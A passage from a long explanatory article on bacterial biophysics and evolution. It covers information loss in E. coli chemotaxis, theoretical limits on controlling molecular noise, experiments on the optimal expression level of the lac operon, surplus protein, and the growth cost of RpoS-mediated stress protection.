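To find out how much information real cells get, the researchers fixed bacteria in place and attached fluorescent labels to CheY and to the enzyme that removes its phosphate. The light from the labels showed how active the kinase CheA was. They recorded how CheA responded to small steps in MeAsp concentration in 442 cells, and how its activity fluctuated at constant concentration in 262 cells. They also tracked free-swimming cells to work out what changes in concentration a cell would meet in a gradient.

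Together these measurements gave an information rate of 0.22 × *g*² bits per second, where *g* is the steepness of the gradient, or the relative change in concentration per millimetre. At a steepness of 0.2, the kinase gets about 0.009 bits per second, or one bit every two minutes. In this gradient, cells climbed at about 0.86 micrometres per second, which is 3.8 percent of their swimming speed. The bound is about 5.8 percent, so the cells reached 66 percent of the maximum. Cells reach this fraction of the maximum in any shallow gradient, because both the speed and the bound rise in proportion to *g*.

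The 66 percent measures how well a cell uses what its kinase detects, taking the way it swims and tumbles as given. In open liquid, an ideal cell would tumble only about as often as random jostling already turns it. A typical *E. coli* tumbles more often than that, which may be better in agar, where cells have to back out of dead ends.

### Where the information goes missing

The 2021 result left open why the kinase gets so little information in the first place. In the 2025 study, Mattingly and colleagues compared the kinase with an ideal observer that registers every molecule reaching the receptors. They described each with a signal-to-noise ratio:

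γ<sub>r</sub> = 2*r* × *g*²σ²τ³ for the arriving molecules

γ<sub>a</sub> = (*G*²/*D*<sub>n</sub>) × *g*²σ²τ for the kinase

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *r* is the number of molecules that arrive per second.
- σ² is the variance of the cell's velocity along the gradient.
- τ is how long the cell keeps roughly the same heading, about 1.2 seconds.
- *G* is how strongly the kinase responds to a relative change in concentration.
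- *D*<sub>n</sub> is how fast the kinase's activity wanders on its own.

In a shallow gradient, the share of the available information that reaches the kinase is then 1/(1 + √(γ<sub>r</sub>/γ<sub>a</sub>))². The steepness cancels out.

The researchers repeated their single-cell measurements with aspartate at three background concentrations. The table applies the formulas to the measured responses, using the noise and swimming figures for 1 micromolar throughout because these changed little with concentration.

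| Aspartate (micromolar) | Molecules arriving per second | γ<sub>r</sub>/*g*² | γ<sub>a</sub>/*g*² | Share of information reaching the kinase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 5.9 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 120,000 | 59 | 1.1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,200,000 | 590 | 1.4 | 0.2% |

At best, a typical cell captures between 1 and 2 percent of the information available in a shallow gradient. When the concentration rises from 1 to 10 micromolar, ten times as many molecules arrive, but the kinase's signal hardly improves. This is because the pathway responds to percentage changes at high concentrations, so extra molecules don't strengthen its response, and the internal noise stays the same. This limit is part of the tradeoff for sensing over such a wide range of concentrations.

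In a gradient with a steepness of 0.4, the share rises to about 10 percent. When the signal is strong, a perfect counter already captures almost all the information about it and gains little from further precision. A poor sensor therefore falls less far behind, so the higher share doesn't mean that the cell counts nearly every molecule. Cells vary, but even the best 5 percent probably come only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell.

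A cell's distance from a physical limit depends heavily on the assumptions used to calculate that limit. An earlier study estimated that a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, was within a factor of about six of the limit. According to Mattingly and colleagues, that study assumed that the cell restarts its estimate every 0.1 seconds, although the signal stays similar for about 0.45 seconds. An ideal cell could average over the longer time. Since γ<sub>r</sub> grows with the cube of this time, the correction puts *Vibrio* about 90 times further from the limit.

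The 2021 and 2025 findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the same pathway. Most of the information is lost between the receptors and the kinase, and the cell makes good use of what remains. The 66 percent figure may understate how well the cell uses it, because the 2021 calculation counted all the information in the kinase's activity about past changes in concentration, while only information about the current change helps a cell climb the gradient.

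Under the bound, climbing speed rises with the square root of information, so a cell that captures 1 percent of what is available should climb at about a tenth of the speed of a cell that counts perfectly and swims the same way. A cell that captures 10 percent should climb at about a third of that speed. In simulations, cells with perfect counting climbed faster than *E. coli* by about the predicted factor.

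### Does the noise slow the cell down?

The biophysicist Robert Endres doubts that wasted information means poor navigation. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that bacteria may not need more information than they get. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) argues that the way bacteria move cancels much of the noise.

His argument starts from the fact that a bacterium never chooses a direction and only adjusts how long each run lasts. Suppose the average run in direction θ lasts

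τ<sub>0</sub> × [1 + α(*g* + *e*) cos θ]

where τ<sub>0</sub> is the average run time without a gradient, α is how strongly the cell responds, and *e* is a random error that averages zero. The error makes some runs too long and others too short, and over many runs these mistakes cancel. The average climbing speed comes to half of α × *g* times the swimming speed, whatever the size of the error.

Larger cells are less tolerant of noise. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* compares concentrations across its body and picks a direction, so an error sends it the wrong way. Endres shows that measurements of how directly these cells travel fall on a single curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio. The measured climbing speed of *E. coli* shows no such dependence.

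The cancellation is correct for a fixed response strength α, but noise affects how strong a response a cell can use. Suppose swimming up the gradient lowers a cell's tumble rate by 2 percent, while noise randomly raises or lowers it by 20 percent. The cell climbs as fast as a noiseless cell with the same 2 percent response. With a tenth of the noise, it could amplify both signal and noise tenfold. Each would then change the tumble rate by 20 percent, and the cell would climb about ten times as fast. With the original noise, the same amplification would require noise swings of 200 percent, which is impossible because a tumble rate can't fall below zero.

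A tenfold cut in noise corresponds to a hundredfold gain in information, so this example also follows the square-root rule. Noise can limit a cell's speed even though adding a little more noise to an existing cell barely harms it.

Endres notes that the cancellation can fail in steeper gradients or when errors are correlated. Kinase noise in real cells lasts around ten seconds, long enough to span several runs, which violates his derivation's assumption that the noise is independent.

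Endres's other evidence fits both accounts. At the higher concentrations where the pathway responds to percentage changes, *E. coli* climbs gradients at about the same speed whatever the background concentration, even though molecule counts are far less noisy when molecules are plentiful. Endres takes this as a sign of robustness to noise, but he also mentions that internal noise may be so large that outside noise no longer matters. The single-cell measurements favour the second explanation, because kinase activity slowly wanders far more than random arrivals of molecules could cause.

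Endres makes a stronger case that a cell can lose most of the available information and still navigate well enough. Climbing a shallow gradient faster might add little to fitness. Populations that migrate together create gradients with a steepness of 1 or more, where a poor sensor works well, and researchers have long selected laboratory strains through that kind of migration. The remaining advantage of a better sensor could even be too small for selection to overcome drift.

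The layout of the receptors also suggests that molecule counting doesn't limit *E. coli*. If it did, spreading the receptors evenly over the surface would work best. *E. coli* instead packs them into dense clusters, which amplify weak signals but probably add noise. The clusters also mix receptors for different attractants, which weakens the response to any one of them.

Mattingly and colleagues propose measuring the information rates of individual cells and mutants to find out what keeps the typical cell below the physical limit. If any of them came close to the limit, that would show that the cell's parts are capable of it. The typical cell would then have to fall short because of the resources that better sensing requires or because the sensor also performs other tasks.

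### The price of a steady number of molecules

Noise also limits how well cells regulate their own contents. In *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) proved that controlling the number of a given kind of molecule takes far more resources than counting molecules outside the cell. The smallest possible standard deviation in the controlled number falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

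In the model, a cell makes and loses the controlled molecules at random. Each of these molecules causes the cell to make signal molecules, also at random moments. A hypothetical controller records when every signal molecule appears and uses the full record to adjust production of the controlled molecules in the best possible way. No real circuit that gets information about the controlled molecules only through such signals could do better.

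Let *N*<sub>1</sub> be the average number of controlled molecules, *N*<sub>2</sub> the number of signal molecules made during one controlled molecule's average lifetime, and *V* the variance of the controlled number divided by the square of its average. Without control, *V* is 1/*N*<sub>1</sub>. With the best possible control,

*V* ≥ 1/[*N*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *N*<sub>2</sub>*V*)]

*N*<sub>2</sub>*V* is the most information that the signals can carry. More signals allow *V* to fall, but the rate of signalling then varies less and carries less information about the remaining fluctuations. When signals are plentiful, *V* can't go below 1/√(*N*<sub>1</sub>*N*<sub>2</sub>). The standard deviation is the average times √*V*, which gives the fourth root.

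For a molecule that averages 100 copies per cell, the bound works out as follows:

| Signal molecules per controlled molecule | Smallest standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 16 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |

Parag and Vinnicombe describe this bound as tight when the signalling rate is proportional to the number of controlled molecules. Tightness matters when judging real cells because a loose bound would make even an excellent controller look poor.

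The burden of making protein could easily stop a cell from reducing noise further well before the noise becomes small. Suppose a cell devotes 0.1 percent of its protein to signal molecules, which slows growth by about 0.2 percent under the two-for-one rule. To halve the remaining noise, it would have to devote 1.6 percent, which would slow growth by about 3 percent. Lestas and colleagues suggest that cells may be so noisy because correcting the noise would take too many resources.

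Passing a signal through several steps makes noise harder to control, because each step loses information. A chain of five steps needs at least 25 times as many events in total as a single step to control noise equally well. If the cell makes signal molecules in bursts, each burst counts as only one event.

Plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, are under strong selection to keep their number per cell steady. If the number varies too much, some daughter cells can receive no copies, and the plasmid risks disappearing from the lineage. The plasmid ColE1, for example, limits its own copying with a short-lived RNA that cells make about ten times a second, or tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. The RNA blocks copying directly, without being translated into protein, which keeps the chain of signals short.

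The theorem would lead one to expect both features. They don't show how close ColE1 comes to the bound, because that depends on how much its copy number varies.

A cell may also have to pay for steadiness with a weaker or slower response. In the simplest feedback, a protein represses its own gene. Kong and Liu show that this reduces the variance, the response time and the sensitivity to an outside signal by the same factor. More elaborate feedback can do better, but only up to a point:

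(variance × response time) / sensitivity² > 1/2

Each quantity in this inequality is relative to its value without feedback. Feedback can therefore cut the variance by at most half without making the response weaker or slower. Cutting it to a quarter while keeping full sensitivity would make the response take at least twice as long. The inequality was derived for two components and also held in simulations with ten. It covers small, lasting responses around a single steady state, so it doesn't directly constrain chemotaxis, where adaptation removes nearly all of the lasting response.

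### Why controllers have to fluctuate

If a controlling molecule stayed constant, it would carry no information about the molecule it controls. Yan, Hilfinger and colleagues, in *Hard Bounds on Molecular Fluctuations in Stochastic Reaction Systems*, reported that reducing the fluctuations of one component inevitably increases those of others. Ripsman, Kell and Hilfinger (2025), in *Using stationary information flows to prove kinetic uncertainty relations*, proved an exact version of this trade-off for networks of any size.

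They compare each component's variance with what it would be if the cell made the component at a constant rate. Call this ratio *R*, and let *T* be the component's average lifetime. Then

the sum of (*R* − 1)/*T* over all components ≥ 0

The proof tracks how much each component's changes add to or subtract from the information that the components carry about one another. In a steady state, these contributions add up to zero. A component that is steadier than it would be without control has an *R* below 1 and makes a negative contribution, because steadying it uses up information. Changes in at least one other component must supply that information, and only a component that varies more than it would without control (an *R* above 1) can do so.

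The penalty depends on the components' lifetimes. Suppose control halves the variance of one component in a two-component loop. If both components last equally long, the variance of the other, the controller, must rise at least 50 percent above its uncontrolled level. If the controller lasts only a sixtieth as long as the component it controls, the minimum increase is less than 1 percent, but the cell has to keep replacing the controller. The true penalty is probably larger, since Ripsman and colleagues consider the bound loose when lifetimes differ by a finite factor.

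A protein whose level varies a lot can therefore still be well regulated, because its variation may keep another component steady. But the theorem doesn't explain why so many of a cell's components are noisy, since one noisy component would be enough to satisfy it even if all the others were steady.

The theorem also assumes that no component directly affects its own production and that each reaction changes the number of only one component. Many reactions in cells violate the second assumption. For example, when a chaperone binds sigma-32, the numbers of free chaperones and free sigma-32 molecules both fall. In the antithetic controller, the two controller molecules destroy each other.

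Reactions that change two kinds of molecule at once can reduce noise below the fourth-root bound, which assumes separate reactions. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Coupled Reaction Networks for Noise Suppression*, analysed an enzyme that switches from an inactive to an active form, while the active form slows production of the inactive one. Each switch removes one inactive molecule and adds one active molecule at the same moment, so the cell doesn't need a separate random event to relay the change. If the inactive form turns over quickly, the variance of the active form falls to about half its uncontrolled level, whereas the bound would allow no less than about 62 percent.

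The advantage of coupling shrinks when the cell uses several precursor molecules to build each controlled molecule. By about ten precursors per controlled molecule, the coupled design no longer beats the bound for separate reactions. Coupling therefore helps most when signals are few, which is also when the cell would gain most from controlling noise with fewer resources.

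## How finely does evolution tune the amount of a protein?

Although a cell needs many signal molecules to hold a protein's number steady, a mutation that changes one DNA letter next to the gene can raise or lower the average number. In a constant environment, selection should push the average towards the level at which the cell grows fastest. Biologists have tested this most thoroughly on the proteins that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose, the sugar in milk.

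### Costs and benefits of digesting lactose

The genes for these proteins lie side by side in a group called the *lac* operon, which the cell reads as a unit. The protein LacY pumps lactose into the cell, and the enzyme LacZ splits it into two simpler sugars. Without lactose, a repressor protein called LacI sits on the DNA and blocks the operon. When lactose enters, the cell turns some of it into a molecule that pulls LacI off the DNA. The cell then makes at least ten thousand copies of LacZ.

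Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, measured how much the Lac proteins slow growth and how much they speed it up. They switched on the operon with IPTG, an artificial molecule that removes LacI but can't be digested by the cell, so they could set the amount of Lac protein separately from the amount of lactose. In cells living on glycerol, a poor food, fully switching on the operon without lactose slowed growth by about 4.5 percent. With plenty of lactose, the same cells grew 10 or 11 percent faster than on glycerol alone.

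Dekel and Alon described the change in growth rate as a benefit minus a cost:

change in growth rate = δ*Z* × *L*/(*L* + *K*) − η*Z*/(1 − *Z*/*M*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *Z* is the amount of Lac protein, with 1 for a normal cell whose operon is fully on.
- *L* is the concentration of lactose.
- *K* is the concentration at which LacY pumps at half its top speed.
- δ is the benefit per unit of protein when lactose is plentiful.
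- η is the cost per unit of protein when there is little of it.
- *M* is the amount that would use up the cell's whole capacity to make protein.

Kalisky, Dekel and Alon (2007), in *Cost–benefit theory and optimal design of gene regulation functions*, give *K* as 0.4 millimolar, *M* as 1.8 and η/δ as 0.12. With these values, a cost of 4.5 percent at *Z* = 1 implies that η is 0.02 and δ is about 0.17.

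A little more protein always adds benefit at the rate δ*L*/(*L* + *K*). It adds cost at the rate η/(1 − *Z*/*M*)², which climbs as *Z* grows. Growth is fastest where the two rates are equal, at

*Z*<sub>best</sub> = *M* × [1 − √((η/δ) × (*L* + *K*)/*L*)]

At 0.5 millimolar lactose, (*L* + *K*)/*L* is 1.8. Multiplying by 0.12 gives 0.216, whose square root is 0.465. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.535, so the best level is 1.8 × 0.535, or 0.96. Below about 0.055 millimolar the formula gives a negative number, which means the cell would do best with no Lac protein.

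Dekel and Alon then let populations evolve at different lactose concentrations for about 500 generations. They kept IPTG in every culture so that each population started with its operon fully on. They diluted the cultures a hundredfold each day, which allowed 6.6 generations a day. The table compares three of the results with the formula.

| Lactose (millimolar) | Predicted best level | Level after evolution |
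|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fell sharply; cells lost part of the operon |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | Stayed close to 1 |
| 2 | 1.12 | Rose above 1 |

No population went much beyond 1.2 or 1.3. The cells grown without lactose had deleted nearly a thousand DNA letters, including the stretch where transcription of the operon begins.

The three results all agree well with the formula, but they don't support it equally. Without lactose, a cell that loses the operon grows more than 4 percent faster, enough to multiply about ten million-fold relative to its rivals in 500 generations. At 0.5 millimolar, lowering the protein level from 1 to the predicted 0.96 would speed growth by less than 0.02 percent, so the level would have stayed the same whether or not 0.96 was the true optimum. At 2 millimolar, the predicted gain is about 0.2 percent, which would only double a mutant's share relative to the ancestor in 500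 generations, far too slowly for a rare mutant to take over. Since the level did rise, the successful mutants probably gained more than the fitted curves imply, or had other helpful mutations.

### Does the cost curve bend?

In a 2014 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the physicist Jeff Gore examined how well the measurements, theory and predictions connect. Single growth measurements varied by 3 or 4 percent, nearly as much as the total slowdown from making the protein, so Dekel and Alon averaged 48 cultures at each level of expression. The averages suggest that each additional amount of protein slows growth more than the last, but Gore thinks a straight line would fit almost as well. Terence Hwa's group later measured the slowdown for several proteins that cells didn't need and did find a straight line.

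The bend matters because the model assumes that the benefit is proportional to the amount of protein. If both lines are straight, the best amount is either none or as much as the cell can make. Dekel and Alon had not tested this assumption, since they measured the benefit only by varying lactose with the operon fully on. Gore suspects that the benefit is what really levels off, because a cell can use only so much sugar.

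The predictions for high lactose also depended on the choice of bent cost curve. Dekel and Alon had two that fitted the growth data equally well. One predicted that cells would evolve to make up to five times the normal amount of protein. Only the other, which has the ceiling *M*, matched what the populations did. The evolution runs at high lactose therefore helped more to choose a cost curve than to test one.

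Researchers also disagree about why expressing the lac proteins burdens the cell. Stoebel, Dean and Dykhuizen (2008), in *The Cost of Expression of Escherichia coli lac Operon Proteins*, found that when lactose is absent, the burden comes from the process of making the proteins, not from the amino acids in them or anything the finished proteins do. Eames and Kortemme (2012) compared 27 redesigned operons and concluded that the main burden comes from LacY's pumping activity. The review *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* treats their result as a warning to modellers, who usually equate a protein's burden with the burden of making it.

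Both findings can be right, because LacY is a burden only when it has something to pump. Perfeito, Ghozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway*, made 13 strains with altered control of the operon and grew each in competition with a strain that lacked the operon. When LacY had nothing to pump, the loss of fitness rose linearly with the amount of Lac protein. With IPTG, which LacY also pumps, the loss was much larger and rose increasingly steeply. A strain without LacY had only the linear loss, even with IPTG.

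Perfeito and colleagues attribute the steep rise to a vicious circle. LacY lets in a proton with every molecule it pumps, which makes the inside of the cell more acidic. This slows growth, and a slowly growing cell dilutes its pumps and protons less, so it slows down further. In their model, steady growth is impossible beyond a certain rate of production and pumping.

Dekel and Alon measured their cost curve in IPTG, so its bend may come partly from LacY pumping IPTG. That would support the existence of an optimum but undermine their explanation for it, because *M* represents a limit on making protein. The cost would then also depend on lactose, which LacY pumps too, but in their formula lactose affects only the benefit.

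### Separating the switch from the sugar

Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues (2011), in *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, found the best expression level of the *lac* operon directly from growth measurements, without a formula for cost or benefit. They fed *E. coli* Pgal, a compound that LacZ can split for food but that doesn't lift LacI's repression of the operon at low concentrations, and controlled expression with IPTG. Cells grew fastest at about 5 micromolar IPTG with 100 micromolar Pgal, and at about 30 micromolar IPTG with 240 micromolar Pgal.

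They then grew populations for about 800 generations in constant mixtures, some of which set the operon's expression at the wrong level for the food supply.

| IPTG (micromolar) | Pgal (micromolar) | Mismatch at the start | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | Far too little Lac protein | Rose to the predicted level in about 200 generations |
| 2 | 350 | Too little | Rose to the predicted level in more than 600 generations |
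| 220 | 350 | Almost none | No significant change |
| 220 | 0 | Far too much | Fell, but several hundred generations later than the fastest rise |

These results support the idea of an optimum more strongly than the 2005 runs, because the predictions didn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve. They also show that the supply of mutations affects how fast a population reaches that optimum. Mutants with less protein had an advantage of about 6.7 percent and mutants with more had about 5.5 percent, yet the increases came sooner. Many different mutations can increase the operon's expression by breaking LacI or its binding site, while few can reduce it.

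Poelwijk and colleagues also alternated populations between two mixtures, in six different pairings. Four populations kept the switch they had, and two evolved an operon that was always on. None evolved a better switch. One reason is that a fixed, intermediate amount of protein can work nearly as well in each of two environments as the best amount for that environment, so a perfect switch would add little benefit. The right mutations may also have been too rare. In *Tradeoffs and Optimality in the Evolution of Gene Regulation* (Poelwijk, de Vos and Tans, 2011), an engineered set of genes controlled by LacI did evolve the best response to a variable environment, so LacI can evolve into a better switch in some circumstances.

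Natural sugars produce a wider range of results. Quan and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Evolution of the Lactose Utilization Network in Experimentally Evolved Populations*, studied 24 populations of *E. coli* after 2,000 generations on glucose, lactose, both together, or the two on alternate days. All six populations on glucose alone, which normally keeps the operon off, retained a working switch. Nearly all clones from the alternating regime had an operon that was always on, usually because a small deletion or insertion had broken LacI. Where both sugars were present together, single-letter changes where LacI binds gave four of the six populations a more sensitive switch that turned on gradually. No population in the other regimes evolved this kind of switch.

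Quan and colleagues put some of these mutations into the ancestor, and the mutations sped up growth in every regime with lactose. The researchers couldn't explain why different regimes favoured different mutations. The same mutations had different effects in a strain that had already evolved, so the best setting for the operon depends partly on the rest of the genome.

Even the switch of ordinary *E. coli* departs slightly from the formula for a constant environment. At high lactose, the formula's best level is about 20 percent above what cells make. Kalisky and colleagues suggest that lactose reaches bacteria in the gut in pulses. Making Lac protein slows a cell's growth almost from the start of a pulse, but the protein takes about a generation to build up. By their equations, the best level at 5 millimolar is 1.15 if the lactose lasts indefinitely, 1.00 if each pulse lasts four generations,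 and 0.84 if it lasts two. For pulses shorter than a third of a generation, the best level is zero.

An experimenter who tested such a cell in constant lactose would therefore conclude that it makes too little protein, although it might be perfectly tuned to the gut. But Kalisky and colleagues already knew the curve when they proposed this explanation, and they also had to invoke random variation between cells to account for its shape at intermediate concentrations. The role of the pulses remains a plausible guess because no one has measured how long they last.

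### Other proteins

The *lac* operon is an unusually favourable case, since its proteins are abundant and have one clear use. In *Massively Parallel Interrogation of the Effects of Gene Expression Levels on Fitness*, Keren, Hausser and colleagues (2016) varied the expression of about 100 yeast genes, testing each at about 100 levels over a 500-fold range. They did this by replacing each gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that determines how often the cell reads the gene. The relationship between expression and growth differed between genes and between environments, and in some environments the normal level wasn't the best one.

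Cells make some proteins in the amount that gives the fastest growth. The review *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* describes experiments in which *E. coli* grew fastest with its normal amount of ATPase, the enzyme complex that makes much of its ATP. Other proteins seem to have a plateau, a range of amounts over which growth barely changes. In *Divergent MLS1 Promoters Lie on a Fitness Plateau for Gene Expression*, Bergen, Olsen and Fay (2016) gave baker's yeast the promoters that eight yeast species use for one metabolic enzyme. The promoters differed in strength, but only one, which barely turned the gene on, detectably slowed growth.

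Changes in the amount of a protein may matter to natural selection even when their effect on fitness is too small to measure in the laboratory. Price and Arkin (2016), in *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*, calculate that making twice or half the best amount of a protein should lower fitness by at least 0.2 times that protein's share of the cell's total protein. For a protein that makes up five parts per million, that is one part in a million. The careful competition experiments in *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2018) measured the fitness of a yeast strain only to within about 0.2 percent. Price and Arkin argue that microbial populations are usually large enough for selection to act on a difference of one part in a million.

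### Why scarce proteins come in excess

A protein can look excessive even at its best level. The earlier figure of 70 percent of essential proteins comes from measurements in the soil bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi*, which readily takes up DNA. In *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness*, Choi, Wiggins and colleagues used this ability to destroy one essential gene at a time. A cell that has lost the gene still has the protein it made earlier. Each division halves the amount per cell, so the size of the surplus can be estimated from the number of divisions before growth stops.

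The median essential protein was seven times as abundant as the cell needed, enough to last almost three divisions without making more. Growth typically continued at full speed and then stopped abruptly. But proteins that cells make in bulk, such as those in ribosomes and ATPase, had little or no surplus. Weighted by how much of each protein the cell makes, the average amount was only 1.6 times the requirement.

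In *Noise robustness and metabolic load determine the principles of central dogma regulation*, Lo, Choi and colleagues (2023) attribute this pattern to chance variation between cells. Suppose a cell stops growing if it has fewer than 100 copies of some protein, and the number per cell varies with a standard deviation of a third of the average. If the cell contains two million protein molecules, every 100 copies slow growth by about 0.01 percent under the two-for-one rule. The table uses the kind of distribution that Lo and colleagues assume and their formula for how much growth a population loses when some of its cells stop growing.

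| Average copies per cell | Cells with too few | Growth lost to shortage | Growth lost to making the protein | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0% | 5.93% | 0.02% | 5.95% |
| 300 | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.03% | 0.58% |
| 400 | 0.055% | 0.079% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 500 | 0.011% | 0.016% | 0.05% | 0.066% |
| 600 | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.06% | 0.064% |
| 1,200 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

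The population grows fastest when the average is between 500 and 600 copies, more than five times the minimum. Doubling the average from 600 roughly doubles the loss, while halving it to 300 makes the loss nine times as large.

Most of this protein is a surplus that protects cells that happen to get fewer copies than average. The average cell would grow just as well with 100 copies and would use fewer resources. But if the average fell to 100, more than half of the cells would have too few. All cells have to carry the surplus because which ones will need it is unpredictable.

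The balance is different for an abundant protein, because extra copies are a real burden and severe shortages are rare. If the minimum were 1 percent of all the cell's protein and the number of copies varied by only 10 percent, the same calculation would put the best average at about 1.4 times the minimum.

The theory predicts the overall trend, but it appears to underestimate the surplus of moderately expressed proteins, and many individual proteins don't fit it. For some proteins, the measured surplus also depends on the method. Researchers measured a surplus of about 400-fold for FtsN, a protein needed for cell division, when they used DNA sequencing, but only about 4-fold when they watched for cells that failed to divide.

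DnaA, the protein that starts copying the chromosome, is an exception that supports the underlying idea. It has essentially no surplus, and it represses its own gene. Such feedback can reduce random variation, so the cell needs a smaller safety margin. Across the genome, tightly regulated proteins tend to have smaller surpluses.

Experiments with yeast also show that variation in expression does the most harm near the best level. *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise* compared 236 versions of one promoter. More variation between cells lowered fitness when average expression was close to the best level, but raised it when the average was far off. When the average is close, cells with higher or lower expression grow more slowly. When it is far off, variation brings some cells closer to the best level, and their faster growth can outweigh the slower growth of cells that end up further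 away.

### Protein on standby

Random variation can explain a surplus of proteins that a cell is using, but *E. coli* also makes many that don't seem to help it in its current environment. Price and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, compared how much of each protein the bacterium makes with how much losing the gene for that protein harms it. In a simple glucose medium, genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31 percent of protein production, or about 22 percent after a correction for genes that can replace one another. Many of these genes matter in other conditions, and Price and colleagues propose that the cell keeps at least 13 percent of its protein in case conditions change.

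If that is right, the standby protein is a far heavier burden than the surplus of any scarce protein. Under the two-for-one rule, the slowdown would be about a quarter, though the rule is unreliable for burdens this large. Some of the protein may also have small benefits that were not detected in the experiments.

*Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs* (O'Brien et al., 2016) used a model of metabolism and protein production to sort the unused protein by function. Most of it prepares the cell to use other nutrients or to withstand stress. Fast-growing cells devote a smaller share of their protein to these tasks than slow-growing cells do, because they need more of it for growth.

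Ribosomes can form a reserve too. Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, examined whether starving cells keep more ribosomes than they need so that they can grow quickly once food returns. For cells that go through repeated famines and feasts, they derived how the optimal size of the reserve depends on the length of the feast. This benefit can't be measured during steady growth, because it comes entirely from the hours after conditions change.

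Cells may keep excess protein because conditions change, or because the excess protects against random variation between cells. Lo and colleagues point out that under the first explanation, a lineage that grows steadily for long enough should evolve to make less of the excess, while under the second, the excess should remain.

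## What does fast growth cost a bacterium?

*E. coli* could grow faster without the protein it keeps for using other foods and surviving stress. In the laboratory, mutants that give up some of this protein often take over the population. Depending on what they gave up, they may need hours to switch to a new food, die sooner when food runs out, or lose much of their resistance to stress.

### Dividing up the protein

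Droste, Planqué and Bruggeman (2026), in *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies*, sort a cell's protein by what it does. In a simplified version of their budget, three fractions add up to the whole:

*Q* + *G* + *P* = 1

*Q* is the protein that the cell needs at any growth rate, such as structural proteins. *G* is the ribosomes and enzymes that make new cell material. *P* is protein that prepares the cell for stress or other foods. Each ribosome and enzyme has a top speed, so *G* limits how fast the cell can grow.

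Suppose *Q* is 0.5 and a cell with no *P* grows at a rate of 1.0 per hour, doubling every 42 minutes. If *P* is 0.1, *G* drops from 0.5 to 0.4, growth slows to 0.8 per hour and doubling takes 52 minutes. After a day of steady growth, the unprotected cell has about 120 times as many descendants as the protected one. Only a severe stress would reverse this. The two types would be equally numerous again if, say, 60 percent of the protected cells survived it but only 0.5 percent of the unprotected cells did.

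Protection slows growth in this way only when protein is scarce. In the model of Droste and colleagues, a cell short of food grows slowly however much protein it has, so it can fill the unused share with *P* without slowing its growth. With more food, *G* expands and *P* shrinks, until *P* reaches zero at a critical growth rate. To grow faster still, the cell has to ferment some of its sugar, which yields less ATP per sugar molecule than respiration but takes less protein per ATP.

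Real cells only partly follow the model. *E. coli* ferments part of its sugar when it grows fast on glucose, so under the model it should have no *P*. But Price and colleagues estimated that at least 13 percent of its protein is on standby in a glucose medium.

### Two regulators for one polymerase

Experiments with underfed bacteria suggest that protection slows growth in a second way. The sigma factor sigma-70, also called RpoD, guides RNA polymerase to the genes for ordinary growth. Beulig, Bafna-Rührer and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-off between resistance and persistence in high cell density cultures*, describe how another sigma factor, RpoS, partly replaces RpoD under stress and regulates more than 500 genes, including some that protect against acid and others that protect against oxygen damage.

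*Compensatory Evolution of Gene Regulation in Response to Stress by Escherichia coli* presents the hypothesis that the cell has too little RNA polymerase to serve both regulators fully. Polymerase bound to RpoS would then be unavailable to transcribe the genes for taking up and processing food. This would slow growth even before the cell had made any protective protein, and even if it had protein to spare.

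The microbiologist Thomas Ferenci and his colleagues studied how selection acts on RpoS in chemostats, vessels that receive fresh medium at a steady rate and overflow at the same rate. The inflow sets the growth rate, and the strain that can sustain that rate on the least food outcompetes the others. Mutants without working RpoS quickly displaced normal cells, whether glucose or nitrogen was scarce, and the populations lost their general stress resistance. The mutants took over fastest, within ten generations, in the slower-growing cultures, where normal cells make more RpoS.

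A mutant that goes from one cell in a thousand to half the population in ten generations has a huge advantage, because it has to double its numbers relative to normal cells in every generation. The simple protein budget predicts no such advantage for underfed cells, although it leaves out the possibility that they use freed protein to build more sugar pumps. Ferenci's group thought competition for RNA polymerase was the most likely explanation.

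Outside the laboratory, losing RpoS seems to be harmful in the long run. *Escherichia coli Lacking RpoS Are Rare in Natural Populations of Non-Pathogens* (Snyder, Gordon and Stoebel, 2012) reports that only 2 percent of wild *E. coli* strains lacked it in a collection the researchers had handled to minimise evolution in storage. Some other collections had suggested a figure above 20 percent. *Genome-wide screen of genetic determinants that govern Escherichia coli growth and persistence* reports that mutants without RpoS grew better in filtered lake water but survived far worse. When the lake's own microbes were present, mutations that lowered RpoS activity gave no advantage.

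Infections may be an exception. *Escherichia coli Genomic Diversity within Extraintestinal Acute Infections Argues for Adaptive Evolution* describes six independent *rpoS* mutations in three patients, which suggests that selection favoured less RpoS during these infections. Such lineages could still be short-lived if they do badly outside the patient.

### Turning down the stress genes

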